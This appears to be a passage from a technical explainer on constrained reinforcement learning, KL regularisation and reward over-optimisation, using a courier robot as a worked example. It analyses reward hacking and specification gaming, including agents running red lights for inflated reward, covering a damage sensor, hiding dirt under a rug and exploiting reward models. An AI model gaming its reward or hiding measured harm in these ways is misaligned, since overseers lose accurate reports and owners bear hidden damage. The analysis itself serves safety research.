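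Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, recommend normalising reward and cost separately before combining them. They measure each signal's influence in standard deviations. By that measure, if reward and cost are combined first, the influence of each depends on the current spread of all the signals, and changing one multiplier also changes the influence of the other signals. Within a single group, however, dividing the combined signal by its standard deviation scales reward and cost by the same factor, so it doesn't change how much reward is needed to offset a unit of cost. It does change how much each group counts in the overall update.

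Separate normalisation performed better in the experiments. On a grid with lava and a battery, separate normalisation gave more consistent results over five runs and used the permitted 1% of violations. Combining before normalising pushed violations close to zero early in training and left the allowance unused. In a driving simulator, separate normalisation raised the overall score from 0.743 to 0.774 on ordinary scenes and from 0.436 to 0.516 on harder ones. Neither version reached the 99% targets for avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable area.

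They also trained language models to give short solutions to school mathematics problems, with correctness as one of the constraints. For the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, normalising the terms separately gave 88.7% correct answers with an average length of 257 tokens, while combining them before normalising gave 73.1% with 120 tokens. A higher effective penalty on wrong answers could also make answers longer and more often correct, so the results don't establish that steadier training caused the difference.

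Separate normalisation also changes what the algorithm optimises, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge. The best constrained policy trades reward against cost at the same rate on every prompt, because otherwise it could gain reward by moving some of the permitted cost to prompts where it brings more reward. With separate normalisation, this rate varies from prompt to prompt. The multiplier can still rise until the average cost meets the limit, but the policy may give up more reward than necessary. Interpreting the learned multiplier as reward lost per unit of cost requires recording both standard deviations for each group and using them to convert it.

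## How far a KL penalty protects against a wrong reward

Developers use a KL penalty to keep a language model close to its reference policy, partly because the reward model makes mistakes. The reward model was trained on responses similar to the reference policy's, so it should be most accurate on those. The same reasoning applies to any agent with an imperfect reward and a trusted reference policy. The protection depends on the temperature and on how often the reference policy behaves in ways that the reward scores wrongly.

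### The penalty as an opponent

Let $r$ be the reward used in training and $\Delta(a)$ the amount by which it overstates the true reward of action $a$, so that the true reward is $r-\Delta$. For a single decision, the identity behind the soft Bellman equation, with $\Delta$ in place of the action values, gives

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,\Delta(a)\ \le\ \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\alpha\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\alpha}.$$

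Now consider only errors for which the last sum is at most 1. The logarithm is then zero or negative, so the KL penalty is at least as large as the average error. The two are equal when $\Delta(a)=\alpha\log(\pi(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a))$, which is the KL offset with its sign reversed. Therefore

$$\sum_a\pi(a)r(a)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\min_{\Delta}\ \sum_a\pi(a)\big[r(a)-\Delta(a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\alpha}\le 1.$$

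Brekelmans and colleagues interpret this as a game in which an imagined opponent sees the policy and then changes the reward within the allowed set. An agent that maximises reward minus the KL penalty also maximises its worst-case return over that set. In a sequence of decisions, the same limit applies in each state.

For the courier with a reference that drives fast 10% of the time and a temperature of 3.64, the opponent's changes are the offsets calculated earlier, −3.34 for fast driving and +0.66 for slow. The sum is then $0.1\times 2.5+0.9\times 0.833=1$, exactly the limit. The opponent can never lower the reward for fast driving by more than $3.64\log 10=8.38$, or the reward for slow driving by more than 0.38. The set thus allows large reductions for actions the reference rarely takes and only small ones for its usual actions. A higher temperature enlarges the set but lowers the agent's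 guaranteed return.

### The guarantee and the courier

An error outside the set can be moved into it by subtracting a constant from $\Delta$ for every action. This gives a guarantee for any error at all:

$$\text{true return}\ \ge\ \text{regularised value}-\alpha\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\alpha}.$$

The regularised value is the training return minus the KL penalty. With many states, the log term is calculated in each state and averaged over the states that the trained policy visits.

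Suppose fast driving is really worth 5 to the courier's owner instead of 10, perhaps because nobody counted the repairs. The error is 5 for fast driving and 0 for slow driving. The regularised value is 6.66 and the log term is

$$3.64\,\log\big(0.9+0.1\,e^{5/3.64}\big)=0.94,$$

so the guarantee is 5.72. The courier drives fast a quarter of the time and actually earns $0.25\times 5+0.75\times 6=5.75$. A courier trained without a penalty always drives fast and earns 5.

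The reference policy, however, earns 5.9, so training made the courier worse than if nobody had trained it. The guarantee doesn't rule this out. It does limit the damage, because the best regularised policy scores at least as well as the reference under the training reward. Combining this with the guarantee shows that its true return can fall below the reference's by at most

$$\alpha\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{(\Delta(a)-\bar\Delta)/\alpha},$$

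where $\bar\Delta$ is the reference's average error. For the courier this is 0.44, and the actual loss is 0.15. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the limit is $\sigma^2/(2\alpha)$, so halving the temperature doubles the possible loss.

### Other versions of the opponent

The opponent can also face a penalty instead of a fixed limit. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) lets the opponent choose any reward, but adds a penalty for moving away from the original. The best regularised value then equals the lowest possible sum of this penalty and the best return under the new reward. For the courier, setting fast driving to 5 and leaving slow driving at 6 gives a penalty of 1.07 and a best return of 6, for a total of 7.07. Setting both actions to 6.66 gives no penalty and a total of 6.66, so the opponent chooses that.

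Husain and colleagues prove this for any concave objective on the occupancy measure, including imitation and pure exploration. They also prove that the regularised policy is optimal for the reward the opponent chooses. With a KL penalty, this second result is not very informative because of the ties described earlier.

*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) studies the entropy bonus. Its set of rewards does not involve a reference policy, so with two actions the errors must satisfy $e^{\Delta_1/\alpha}+e^{\Delta_2/\alpha}\le 1$. Zero error gives a sum of 2, so the original reward is not in the set. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that the set also seemed to imply that more regularisation can make a policy less robust. Replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty towards a uniform reference removes both oddities. The two differ only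 by a constant, but the constant matters because the guarantee is about the size of the objective.

Eysenbach and Levine also cover changes in the dynamics, under stricter conditions. The agent must train on a pessimistic reward, which adds a bonus for unpredictable transitions to the logarithm of the original reward, and the temperature must be fairly high. In one test, a robot learned to push a puck to a goal, and obstacles appeared only after training. The policy trained with an entropy bonus often went around them, while the one trained without it almost always hit them.

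A designer who knows which errors to expect can start from a set of possible errors and derive the regulariser that protects against them, as Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) do in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*. If the errors in a state can be any vector of length at most $R$, the penalty is $R$ times the length of the vector of action probabilities. On a 5×5 grid with uncertain rewards and dynamics, their method evaluated a policy in 0.02 seconds, compared with 54.8 seconds for an explicit search for the worst case.

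For the courier, the set with $R=5$ includes the error of 5 on fast driving, but also an error of 5 on slow driving. The best policy for this set drives fast 84% of the time and has a guaranteed return of 5.08. The KL-regularised courier's worst-case return over the same set is only 3.05, because it mostly drives slowly and slow driving might be the overrated action. The KL penalty did well in the earlier example because the reference policy already avoided the overrated action, and in general it protects the agent only to the extent that the reference policy avoids overrated actions.

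Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use the same vocabulary for a different problem, in which an opponent changes what the agent observes but not the reward. They unify three existing regularisers by showing that each helps to bound the return lost to such an attack. Every bound includes a penalty on how much the policy's action probabilities change when the opponent disturbs its observations. They treat the weight on the regulariser as a multiplier and learn it during training, as with the damage limit. A policy whose action probabilities don't change under this kind of attack can still pursue the wrong reward.

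The constants in these bounds are large. The simplest bound multiplies the average change in action probabilities by twice the largest reward divided by $(1-\gamma)^2$. With rewards between 0 and 10 and $\gamma=0.99$, this factor is 200,000, while no policy can collect a total discounted reward of more than 1,000.

### Over-optimisation

The more often the courier drives fast, the lower its true return. More commonly, training on an imperfect reward helps at first and does harm later. Suppose instead that driving fast is really worth 8 and that the courier can also run red lights. The training reward counts only speed, so it gives 12 for running red lights, although the true value of doing so is 0. The reference policy drives slowly 90% of the time, drives fast 9.9% and runs red lights 0.1%.

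| Temperature | KL divergence (nats) | Training return | True return | Guaranteed true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 6.40 | 6.19 | – |
| 4 | 0.07 | 6.94 | 6.44 | 6.32 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 7.84 | 6.81 | 6.10 |
| 1 | 1.68 | 9.58 | 7.25 | 2.80 |
| 0.5 | 3.27 | 10.70 | 5.16 | 0.52 |
| 0.25 | 6.62 | 11.94 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

As the temperature falls, the courier first switches from slow to fast driving, which is a real improvement, and then starts running red lights. The training return rises all the way down the table, so it can't be used to detect this change. At a temperature of 4, the guarantee is higher than the reference's true return, so a designer who knew the errors could prove in advance that training would help. At a temperature of 1, the courier does better still, but the guarantee is too weak to prove it.

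An overrated action starts to dominate when its extra reward exceeds the temperature times the natural logarithm of one over its probability under the reference. If the reference produces some kind of response once in a million times, that logarithm is 13.8, so at a temperature of 0.1 an extra reward of 1.4 is enough to make the response common.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton named this pattern over-optimisation in a 2022 study of language models, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. According to the summary in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), the true quality of the responses began to fall once the KL divergence grew too large, at least with small reward models. Later researchers have asked which kinds of error cause the fall and whether a different penalty would prevent it.

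### Heavy-tailed errors

The guarantee contains the average of $e^{\Delta/\alpha}$ under the reference, and this average can be infinite. The error $\Delta$ has a heavy upper tail if its chance of exceeding $x$ under the reference shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$. In that case, the average is infinite at every temperature $\alpha$, and the guarantee gives no finite bound.

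Kwa and colleagues prove that the failure is not just a weakness of the bound. If the training reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any chosen reward level and any positive KL divergence, some policy has a higher average reward and a lower divergence. They construct such a policy by making the highest-reward responses slightly more common.

For example, suppose the chance that the error exceeds $x$ is $1/x^3$ for any $x$ above 1, and a policy raises the probability of errors above a threshold $t$ to $10/t$. The average error then rises by about 15 whatever the threshold. The KL divergence is 0.15 nats when $t=1{,}000$ and 0.0003 nats when $t$ is one million. If the error is unrelated to quality, the average reward rises by about 15 with no improvement in quality. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the average error could rise by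 at most 0.55 and 0.024 at these two divergences.

Training may not find a policy that combines high reward with a tiny divergence, because such policies are only one family among many that score well. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence are more likely to grow together. They are less hopeful about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. Once the reward is large, making the exploits more extreme raises it further while adding little divergence, and they expect true quality to end up near that of the reference policy.

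One test of whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores used a model with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion. The models scored 30,000 random strings of tokens and 16,000 texts written by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, but it was unclear whether Starling's scores on random strings had heavy tails.

They also searched for strings that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring one was about 2.6 above the average response, but its log probability under the language model was about −1,340. Using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats to the KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, so at any temperature above about 0.002 the penalty would exceed the gain. This is reassuring about these two models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings, and both models are small and old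 by current standards. The tests also measured only the tails of the reward, so the tails of the error have to be inferred.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error in the reward has light tails and is independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then true quality grows without limit as the temperature falls. This result conflicts with the over-optimisation seen in practice, and they think the most likely explanation is that errors do depend on quality.

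One of their examples shows how much this matters. Quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward is exact for responses more than one standard deviation from average, and for the rest it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. At every level of quality the error averages zero. Yet if one selects responses with higher and higher scores, nearly all of them come from the noisy middle group, so their average quality never grows without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It is in fact 1, because the better responses in the middle group pass a high threshold more often.)

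A bounded reward cannot have heavy tails, so clipping the reward is a simple protection. But clipping can also introduce an error, because a trading agent with clipped profits receives the same reward for a very large loss as for a loss at the clipping limit.

### Penalising visits instead of actions

A penalty on action probabilities has a second weakness when rewards accumulate over time. Suppose the courier starts at a depot, where the reference takes the usual route 99.9% of the time and otherwise drives to a loading bay and stays there. A faulty sensor in the bay adds to the reward at every step. At $\gamma=0.99$, a policy that always goes to the bay spends 99% of its discounted time there. It differs from the reference only in its first action, so its average KL penalty is the temperature times $0.01\log 1{,}000\approx 0.07$. A false bonus slightly larger than this at each step in the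 bay can outweigh the penalty.

A KL penalty on the occupancy measure applies to all the time spent in the bay. The divergence between the two occupancy measures is $\log 1{,}000=6.9$ nats, a hundred times as much.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend penalising visits for this reason, and also replacing the KL divergence with the $\chi^2$ divergence:

$$\chi^2(\rho\,\|\,\rho_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\rho(s,a)^2}{\rho_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}-1.$$

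Under one definition of reward hacking, a reward is reasonable but imperfect if it has a positive correlation $c$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. It may be wrong by any amount elsewhere. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a reward leads to a lower true return than the reference policy earns.

To see how the correlation leads to a guarantee, measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference. The training reward is then $c$ times the true reward plus a remainder with standard deviation $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the reference to another policy changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. It follows that

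$$\text{true gain}\ \ge\ \frac1c\Big(\text{training gain}-\sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),$$

with each gain measured from the reference and in its own standard deviations.

For the courier that can run red lights, the correlation is 0.89. A $\chi^2$ penalty reweights the reference by a linear function of the reward, whereas a KL penalty uses an exponential one. With a $\chi^2$ coefficient of 0.2, the courier drives fast 98.5% of the time and runs red lights 1.5% of the time. It is guaranteed a true return of at least 7.36 and earns 7.88. With a KL penalty, its true return is at most 7.26 at any temperature. The $\chi^2$ penalty would be the worse choice if running red lights were as valuable as the training reward makes it, because the penalty makes the agent slow to adopt anything the reference rarely does.

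The $\chi^2$ divergence also works with some heavy-tailed errors, because the bound from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality needs only a finite variance, which the errors in the $1/x^3$ example have. Moving the threshold in that example from 1,000 to one million reduces the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 but raises the $\chi^2$ divergence from about 100,000 to about 100 million. Kwa and colleagues note that their result also applies to a KL penalty on occupancy measures, so penalising visits doesn't solve the problem of heavy tails by itself.

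Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and RLHF. In the traffic task, the training reward was average vehicle speed, while the true reward favoured shorter total commuting time. In all four settings, the training reward correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but optimising it without a penalty gave a lower true return than the reference policy. Penalties on occupancy measures gave a higher true return than penalties on action probabilities in every environment. In some environments, the researchers struggled to find an action penalty strength that prevented reward hacking and still allowed real improvement. The $\chi^2$ version was less sensitive to its coefficient than the KL version and often gave a higher return.

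The penalty takes extra work to compute because the agent's occupancy measure is unknown. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the agent's visits from the reference policy's, then estimate the divergence from its output. The depot problem matters less for language models, because their token penalties already add up to the divergence between whole responses. The main change for them would be from KL to $\chi^2$.

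### Errors the opponent would not choose

The mathematics of the penalty determines the opponent's set of rewards, so the set may not include the mistakes designers make. For example, the KL set never includes a reward that overrates one action and is right about all the others, because the opponent must offset every overstatement with an understatement in the same state. Laidlaw and colleagues make a related objection to methods that assume the error is at most some constant. They find that in realistic cases of reward hacking, the training reward can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states.

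The guarantee with the log term also covers errors outside the set, but it weakens to account for them. Even an enormous error does no harm if the reference is unlikely enough to produce a response that triggers it. The difficulty is then in estimating the log term, which can depend almost entirely on events too rare to appear in a sample. Suppose a developer checks 10,000 of the reference's responses and finds none that the reward model badly overrates. The true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. At that rate and a temperature of 0.1, an undetected flaw that adds more than 0.8 to the reward could dominate the trained model's responses.

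Estimating the correlation in Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee from samples has the same problem. The courier's reference policy runs a red light once in 1,000 steps on average, so a sample of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of containing no such step. The estimated correlation is then exactly 1, and the formula implies that no penalty is needed.

A designer can also choose the uncertainty set first, as Derman and colleagues do, or use a limit that doesn't depend on the tail of the reward error, such as a quantilizer's ratio bound. Another option is to constrain the harm directly, but then the designer has to measure that harm correctly.

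Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has with imperfect rewards. The reward models they tested had light tails, which helps, but a developer who moves to a new source of reward can't assume that its errors will also be light-tailed.

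## Choosing between a reward term, a penalty and a constraint

A designer has to decide whether to express each requirement as a reward term, a penalty or a constraint. The choice matters despite the equivalence between constraints and reward offsets, because forms that initially lead to the same policy respond differently when rewards, costs or the environment change.

### A procedure

The designer can ask these questions about each requirement, in this order:

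1. Must it hold every single time? If so, remove the offending actions from the agent's choices, or enforce the rule in some other way outside the objective.
2. Does anyone know what a unit of the cost is worth in units of reward? If so, subtract that amount from the reward.
3. Is there a level that the cost must not exceed, which someone could defend without having seen any training results? If so, use a constraint.
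4. Is the aim to stay near behaviour that people already trust? If so, use a regulariser, such as a KL penalty.

A reward term makes the agent trade one quantity for another at a fixed rate, however large the amounts. If repairs cost the courier's owner 2 per unit of damage, fast driving is worth 8 and slow driving 6, so the courier always drives fast and the owner pays for the repairs. A constraint holds the agent to a set level, however much reward it gives up. Under the limit of 0.25, the courier drives fast a quarter of the time whether fast driving earns 7 or 70. A KL penalty keeps the agent close to the reference policy, even where that policy is bad, and makes the agent slow to adopt good actions that the reference rarely takes.

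A designer may know only that one goal matters more than another. *Lexicographic* methods, which *CONCUR* (2026) lists as an alternative to constraints, maximise rewards in a fixed order of priority. A lower goal then matters only when policies tie on the higher ones. This is a much stricter priority than most designers intend.

Thresholds are easiest to state when the cost records whether an event happened. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, recommend costs that are 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the share of steps with the event, so the designer can set a limit such as "at most 1% of steps". With other costs, designers may first have to train an agent without constraints to learn which values are typical. Designers can also easily reverse a requirement on a 0-or-1 cost by swapping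 the 0 and the 1. Reversing the sign of a penalty is riskier, because an agent may end an episode early to escape penalties or prolong it to collect bonuses.

### Budgets and prohibitions

An agent with a limit on an average will go all the way to the limit if doing so raises its reward. The courier could avoid all damage, but it does the full 0.25 units per step because each unit raises its reward by 4. If a chatbot may give harmful answers to 1% of prompts, it may give 10,000 of them in a million prompts, and training will favour harmful answers where they raise the reward most.

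In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) set out to prohibit harmful responses. They trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model that gives harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. They wanted every response to have a cost score of zero or less, but reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, so they limited the average cost score instead, with an adjustable margin.

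Negative scores loosen this budget, because three harmless responses that score −2 each offset one harmful response that scores 6. A designer can prevent this by counting negative scores as zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) defines a response as safe only if its own score is zero or less.

Language models do use up such budgets. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), loosening the cost threshold lowered the model's harmlessness score and raised its helpfulness score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF, which limits the average cost, also gives no formal guarantee that the trained model is likely to meet that limit. Later methods replace the average limit with a high-confidence guarantee or a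 constraint on the whole distribution of costs, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026).

Once the agent is safely under a limit, the multiplier is zero and the constraint gives it no reason to improve further. In Dai and colleagues' third round of training, the model was already safe enough, and it maintained its harmlessness without increasing it much.

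If less damage is worth something even below the limit, the designer needs a reward term as well as the limit. Suppose the owner adds a term that subtracts 1 from the courier's reward per unit of damage and keeps the limit of 0.25. The multiplier then falls from 4 to 3, so the total penalty per unit stays at 4. The reward term can change the courier's behaviour only when the limit is slack.

### Multipliers as prices

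The multiplier on a tight constraint is the extra return per unit of loosening, which people who did not train the agent can compare with the cost of the harm. Loosening the courier's damage limit by 0.01 adds 0.04 to the return. If customers' claims cost the firm 9 per unit of damage, the last 0.01 of damage earns 0.04 and costs 0.09, so the limit is too loose. If claims cost 2 per unit, the limit gives up more return than it saves in claims, though a law or contract may still require it.

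Multipliers can also show that limits are inconsistent. Suppose two depots of the same size have the same damage limit, but the multiplier is 4 at one and 12 at the other. Moving 0.01 of permitted damage from the first depot to the second leaves total damage unchanged and raises the total return by 0.08.

An auditor needs to know a multiplier's units. Roy and colleagues keep their multipliers from growing too large by making the weights on the reward and all the costs sum to one, so a constraint's shadow price is the weight on its cost divided by the weight on the reward. If the objective includes a KL penalty, the shadow price measures the gain in return net of that penalty. A single reading can also mislead when the multiplier has not settled, as in the courier's training cycle.

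### Experiments with constraints and fixed penalties

Roy and colleagues tested how hard it is to find good penalties by trial and error. They were at the video-game company Ubisoft, where designers want computer-controlled characters to behave in particular ways. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained a separate agent for every combination.

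When the marker was the only requirement, all seven agents met it, and many also did the task well. When the lava requirement was added, only 2 of 49 agents met both requirements and did the task well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 agents met them all and did the task well. The grid of weights was coarse, so a good set may exist between the values tested, but the number of training runs needed to find it grows quickly with each added requirement.

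Agents trained with learned multipliers could meet each of five requirements when it was imposed alone. With all five imposed at once, the agent met the requirements but settled into a trivial behaviour and never learned the main task. Adding a sixth constraint, to reach the goal in 99% of episodes, solved this. Learning became faster still when the multiplier on this constraint could also raise the weight on the main reward. Using constraints therefore still took some design work, because the goal itself had to be turned into a constraint. In a larger game world with uneven terrain and buildings, an agent met four requirements and completed the task, though this took up to 50 million steps.

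Dai and colleagues compared a learned multiplier with fixed weights on harm of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but in GPT-4's evaluations these models still improved less than the one trained with the learned multiplier. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier should do about as well when a KL penalty removes the ties. The learned multiplier's advantage may therefore come from the gaps between the seven fixed weights, or from how the multiplier changed during training.

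Their best-known result is that the share of harmful responses to test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45% over three rounds, as judged by crowdworkers. The later rounds also included new prompts from red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, and new human labels, so it is unknown how much of the fall came from the constraint.

Labellers also agreed with each other more often when they judged the two goals separately, 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. This is a reason to measure requirements separately even if the designer later combines them with fixed weights.

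Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied several reward models used together to represent different aspects of what people want. Moskovitz and colleagues found that the level beyond which each reward model is over-optimised depends strongly on how the models correlate with one another. They therefore used constraints to keep each score within its useful range, with the multipliers as weights that change during training, and report better results on their evaluations. For the courier that could run red lights, such a limit would hold the training return at about 9.6, where the true return was close to its best, instead of letting it climb to 11.9.

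Finding those levels requires a measure of quality that is more reliable than the reward models. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) re-implemented the method with a single reward model. It trained agents several times without a KL penalty, compared their rewards with the scores of a trusted model, and used the most cautious level found. Moskovitz and colleagues also propose a search that finds the levels during a single run.

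Learned multipliers do not always work well. *L3Ms* (2024) compared them with logarithmic barriers for training helpful and harmless language models, and found the multipliers extremely sensitive to the learning rate. The models trained with barriers satisfied their constraints and also predicted the main task's text better.

### The case for constraints and the case for penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that designers should stop handling non-negotiable requirements with fixed penalties, in which a cost is multiplied by a constant and added to the objective.

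They first argue that a fixed penalty may be unable to produce the right solution. Suppose we want to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x\le 0.5$. The answer is $x=\pi/6$. If we instead minimise $\cos x+c\sin x$, the answer is $\pi/2$ for any $c$ below 1 and 0 for any $c$ above 1, so no coefficient gives $\pi/6$. The agent with two identical-looking rooms had the same problem. The simple multiplier update also fails on the cosine example, but it converges to $\pi/6$ if we add a strong enough proportional term.

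They also argue that penalties take a lot of computation to tune, because the designer wants a quantity to reach a certain level, but the coefficient only sets how heavily that quantity counts against the rest of the objective. In one test, at least half of a neural network's weights had to be zero. Finding a suitable penalty coefficient took seven complete training runs, while a constrained method can meet the requirement in one.

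In another test, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one of two classes. None of 20 penalty coefficients, spread over six orders of magnitude, brought the average to within one percentage point of 70%. With learned multipliers, 15 of 20 step sizes from the same grid succeeded. Accuracy at the required level was 84%, compared with 74% for the closest fixed penalty. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might find a good coefficient. The multipliers added about 5% to the training time in this test and under 2% to that in the other. Neither test involved reinforcement learning, where the constrained quantities depend on the agent's behaviour and are harder to measure.

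The remaining argument for a constraint is accountability. Lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes a requirement but can look like ordinary tuning. Raising a constraint's stated limit is a visible change that others can dispute, and anyone can check whether the final agent meets the limit.

This argument depends on where the threshold comes from. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* uses a cost threshold of 1.495 because it gave a good balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Latham and Moharrami set their minimum for helpfulness 70% of the way from the reference policy's score to that of a policy that maximises helpfulness alone. These choices are reasonable for comparing methods, but an auditor can't use a threshold that comes from the training results as an independent standard.

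The first argument for penalties is that they are simple. The designer has one objective, which any standard training program can maximise, and does not have to tune a second learning process that may oscillate. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit preferences, regularisers and quantities with no clear threshold, and that a moderately tuned penalty is often good enough. They also concede that an agent may meet a limit in training and break it on new data, though penalties do not prevent this either.

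A penalty also works when nobody knows whether the limit is achievable. In the earlier example, even slow driving causes damage of 0.1, which is over the limit, so the multiplier never settles. A fixed penalty of 5 makes slow driving worth 5.5 and fast driving 5, so the courier does as little damage as it can. Roy and colleagues tested what happens with an impossible limit by requiring an agent never to touch the ground. The multiplier kept growing until the agent's value estimates diverged and its performance collapsed. Their method, which makes the weights sum to one, prevented the collapse.

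Ramirez and colleagues do not object to one form of fixed penalty, which applies only to the part of the cost above the limit. For the courier, this penalty subtracts $\kappa\max(0,\,p-0.25)$ from the return $6+4p$. For any $\kappa$ above 4, the only optimal policy is $p=0.25$, and there is no multiplier to train. The designer needs to know only that $\kappa$ is large enough. However, the penalty depends on the courier's average damage, so the designer cannot write it as a fixed reward for each step. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also uses a fixed penalty to impose a safety constraint on language models.

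On this evidence, a constraint is the better choice when the threshold comes from outside the project and the cost is easy to measure. A penalty is better when the designer knows how much reward a given reduction in cost is worth, when there is no natural threshold, or when the designer is still finding out what is achievable.

### When the cost measure is wrong

A constraint on damage limits only measured damage. Suppose the courier can cover its damage sensor, which lowers its reward by 1 per step. Fast driving with the sensor covered earns 9 and causes no measured damage. The best policy under the limit is to drive fast all the time and cover the sensor on three steps out of four. This policy earns an average of 9.25 per step, with measured damage of 0.25 and real damage of 1.

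The multiplier makes this worse, because it raises the reward for hiding damage until the measured average meets the limit. When the multiplier is above 1, the courier does better by covering the sensor than by driving fast with it uncovered. Once the courier has learned to cover the sensor, the multiplier settles at 1 instead of 4. A sharp fall in the multiplier when nothing else has changed is therefore a reason to suspect that the agent has found a way around the measurement.

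*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) studies a simulated robot that cleans a grid of 25 squares. Four squares are dirty and one holds a bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin, one unit at a time, or cover it with a rug. A sensor counts the squares that look clean, and supplies the reward rather than a cost. Trained on the sensor alone, the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 but took no dirt to the bin.

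To correct this, Osei added a cost of 1 for covering dirt and a cost of 1 for still carrying dirt at the end of an episode, with a fixed multiplier of 2. The retrained robot had the same sensor score, covered no dirt and put two units of dirt in the bin.

In this small world the cost measures the sensor's error exactly. Every unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view ends up under a rug, in the bin or in the robot's hands, so

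$$\text{dirt that looks gone}=\text{dirt in the bin}+\text{cost}.$$

If a program capped the total cost of each episode at $K$, the bin would always contain at least the amount of dirt that looks gone minus $K$. A limit on the average cost would not guarantee this in every episode. Osei did not test such a hard limit.

The accounting also shows that retraining did not fully solve the problem. Three units looked gone, two were in the bin and the cost was 1, so the retrained robot was still holding one unit when time ran out. Osei, however, describes the final policy as free of abandonment.

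The experiment does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the retrained robot also had 800 training episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, later experience overwrote the demonstrations in memory, and the robot's real cleaning fell back towards its original level. All training used a single grid layout.

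Osei could write an exact cost because the world was small and the ways of cheating were already known. Designers of larger systems rarely have this advantage. In Safe RLHF, the cost model trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified about 86% of test responses as safe or unsafe. Training against such a model favours harmful responses that it wrongly labels safe. Strong optimisation can turn small errors of this kind into systematic exploitation, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Whoever checks the final agent should therefore use a cost measure that was not used in training.

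### A worked specification

Suppose a firm wants a new courier robot and gives the designer six requirements. The robot makes four steps a day, and its human drivers have driven fast 10% of the time.

| Requirement | Form | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver quickly | reward | 10 for fast, 6 for slow |
| Don't waste electricity | reward term | 0.5 per unit; fast uses 2 units, slow uses 1 |
| Never run a red light | removed action | the control program blocks it |
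| Average damage of at most 0.25, by contract | constraint | limit of 0.24 in training |
| More than 2 units of damage on at most 5% of days | constraint | daily damage added to the state if needed |
| Drive much as our drivers do | KL penalty | temperature 1, reference fast 10% |

After electricity, fast driving is worth 9 and slow driving 5.5. Driving slowly meets every limit with room to spare, and the reference policy allows it, so the constraints are strictly feasible. With a multiplier $\lambda$ on damage, the best odds of driving fast are

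$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac19\,e^{3.5-\lambda}.$$

Without the damage limit, the courier would drive fast 79% of the time. To bring this down to 24%, the multiplier has to be 2.46. The courier then earns 6.34 per step after electricity costs. The KL penalty removes the tie, so this policy is the only optimal one.

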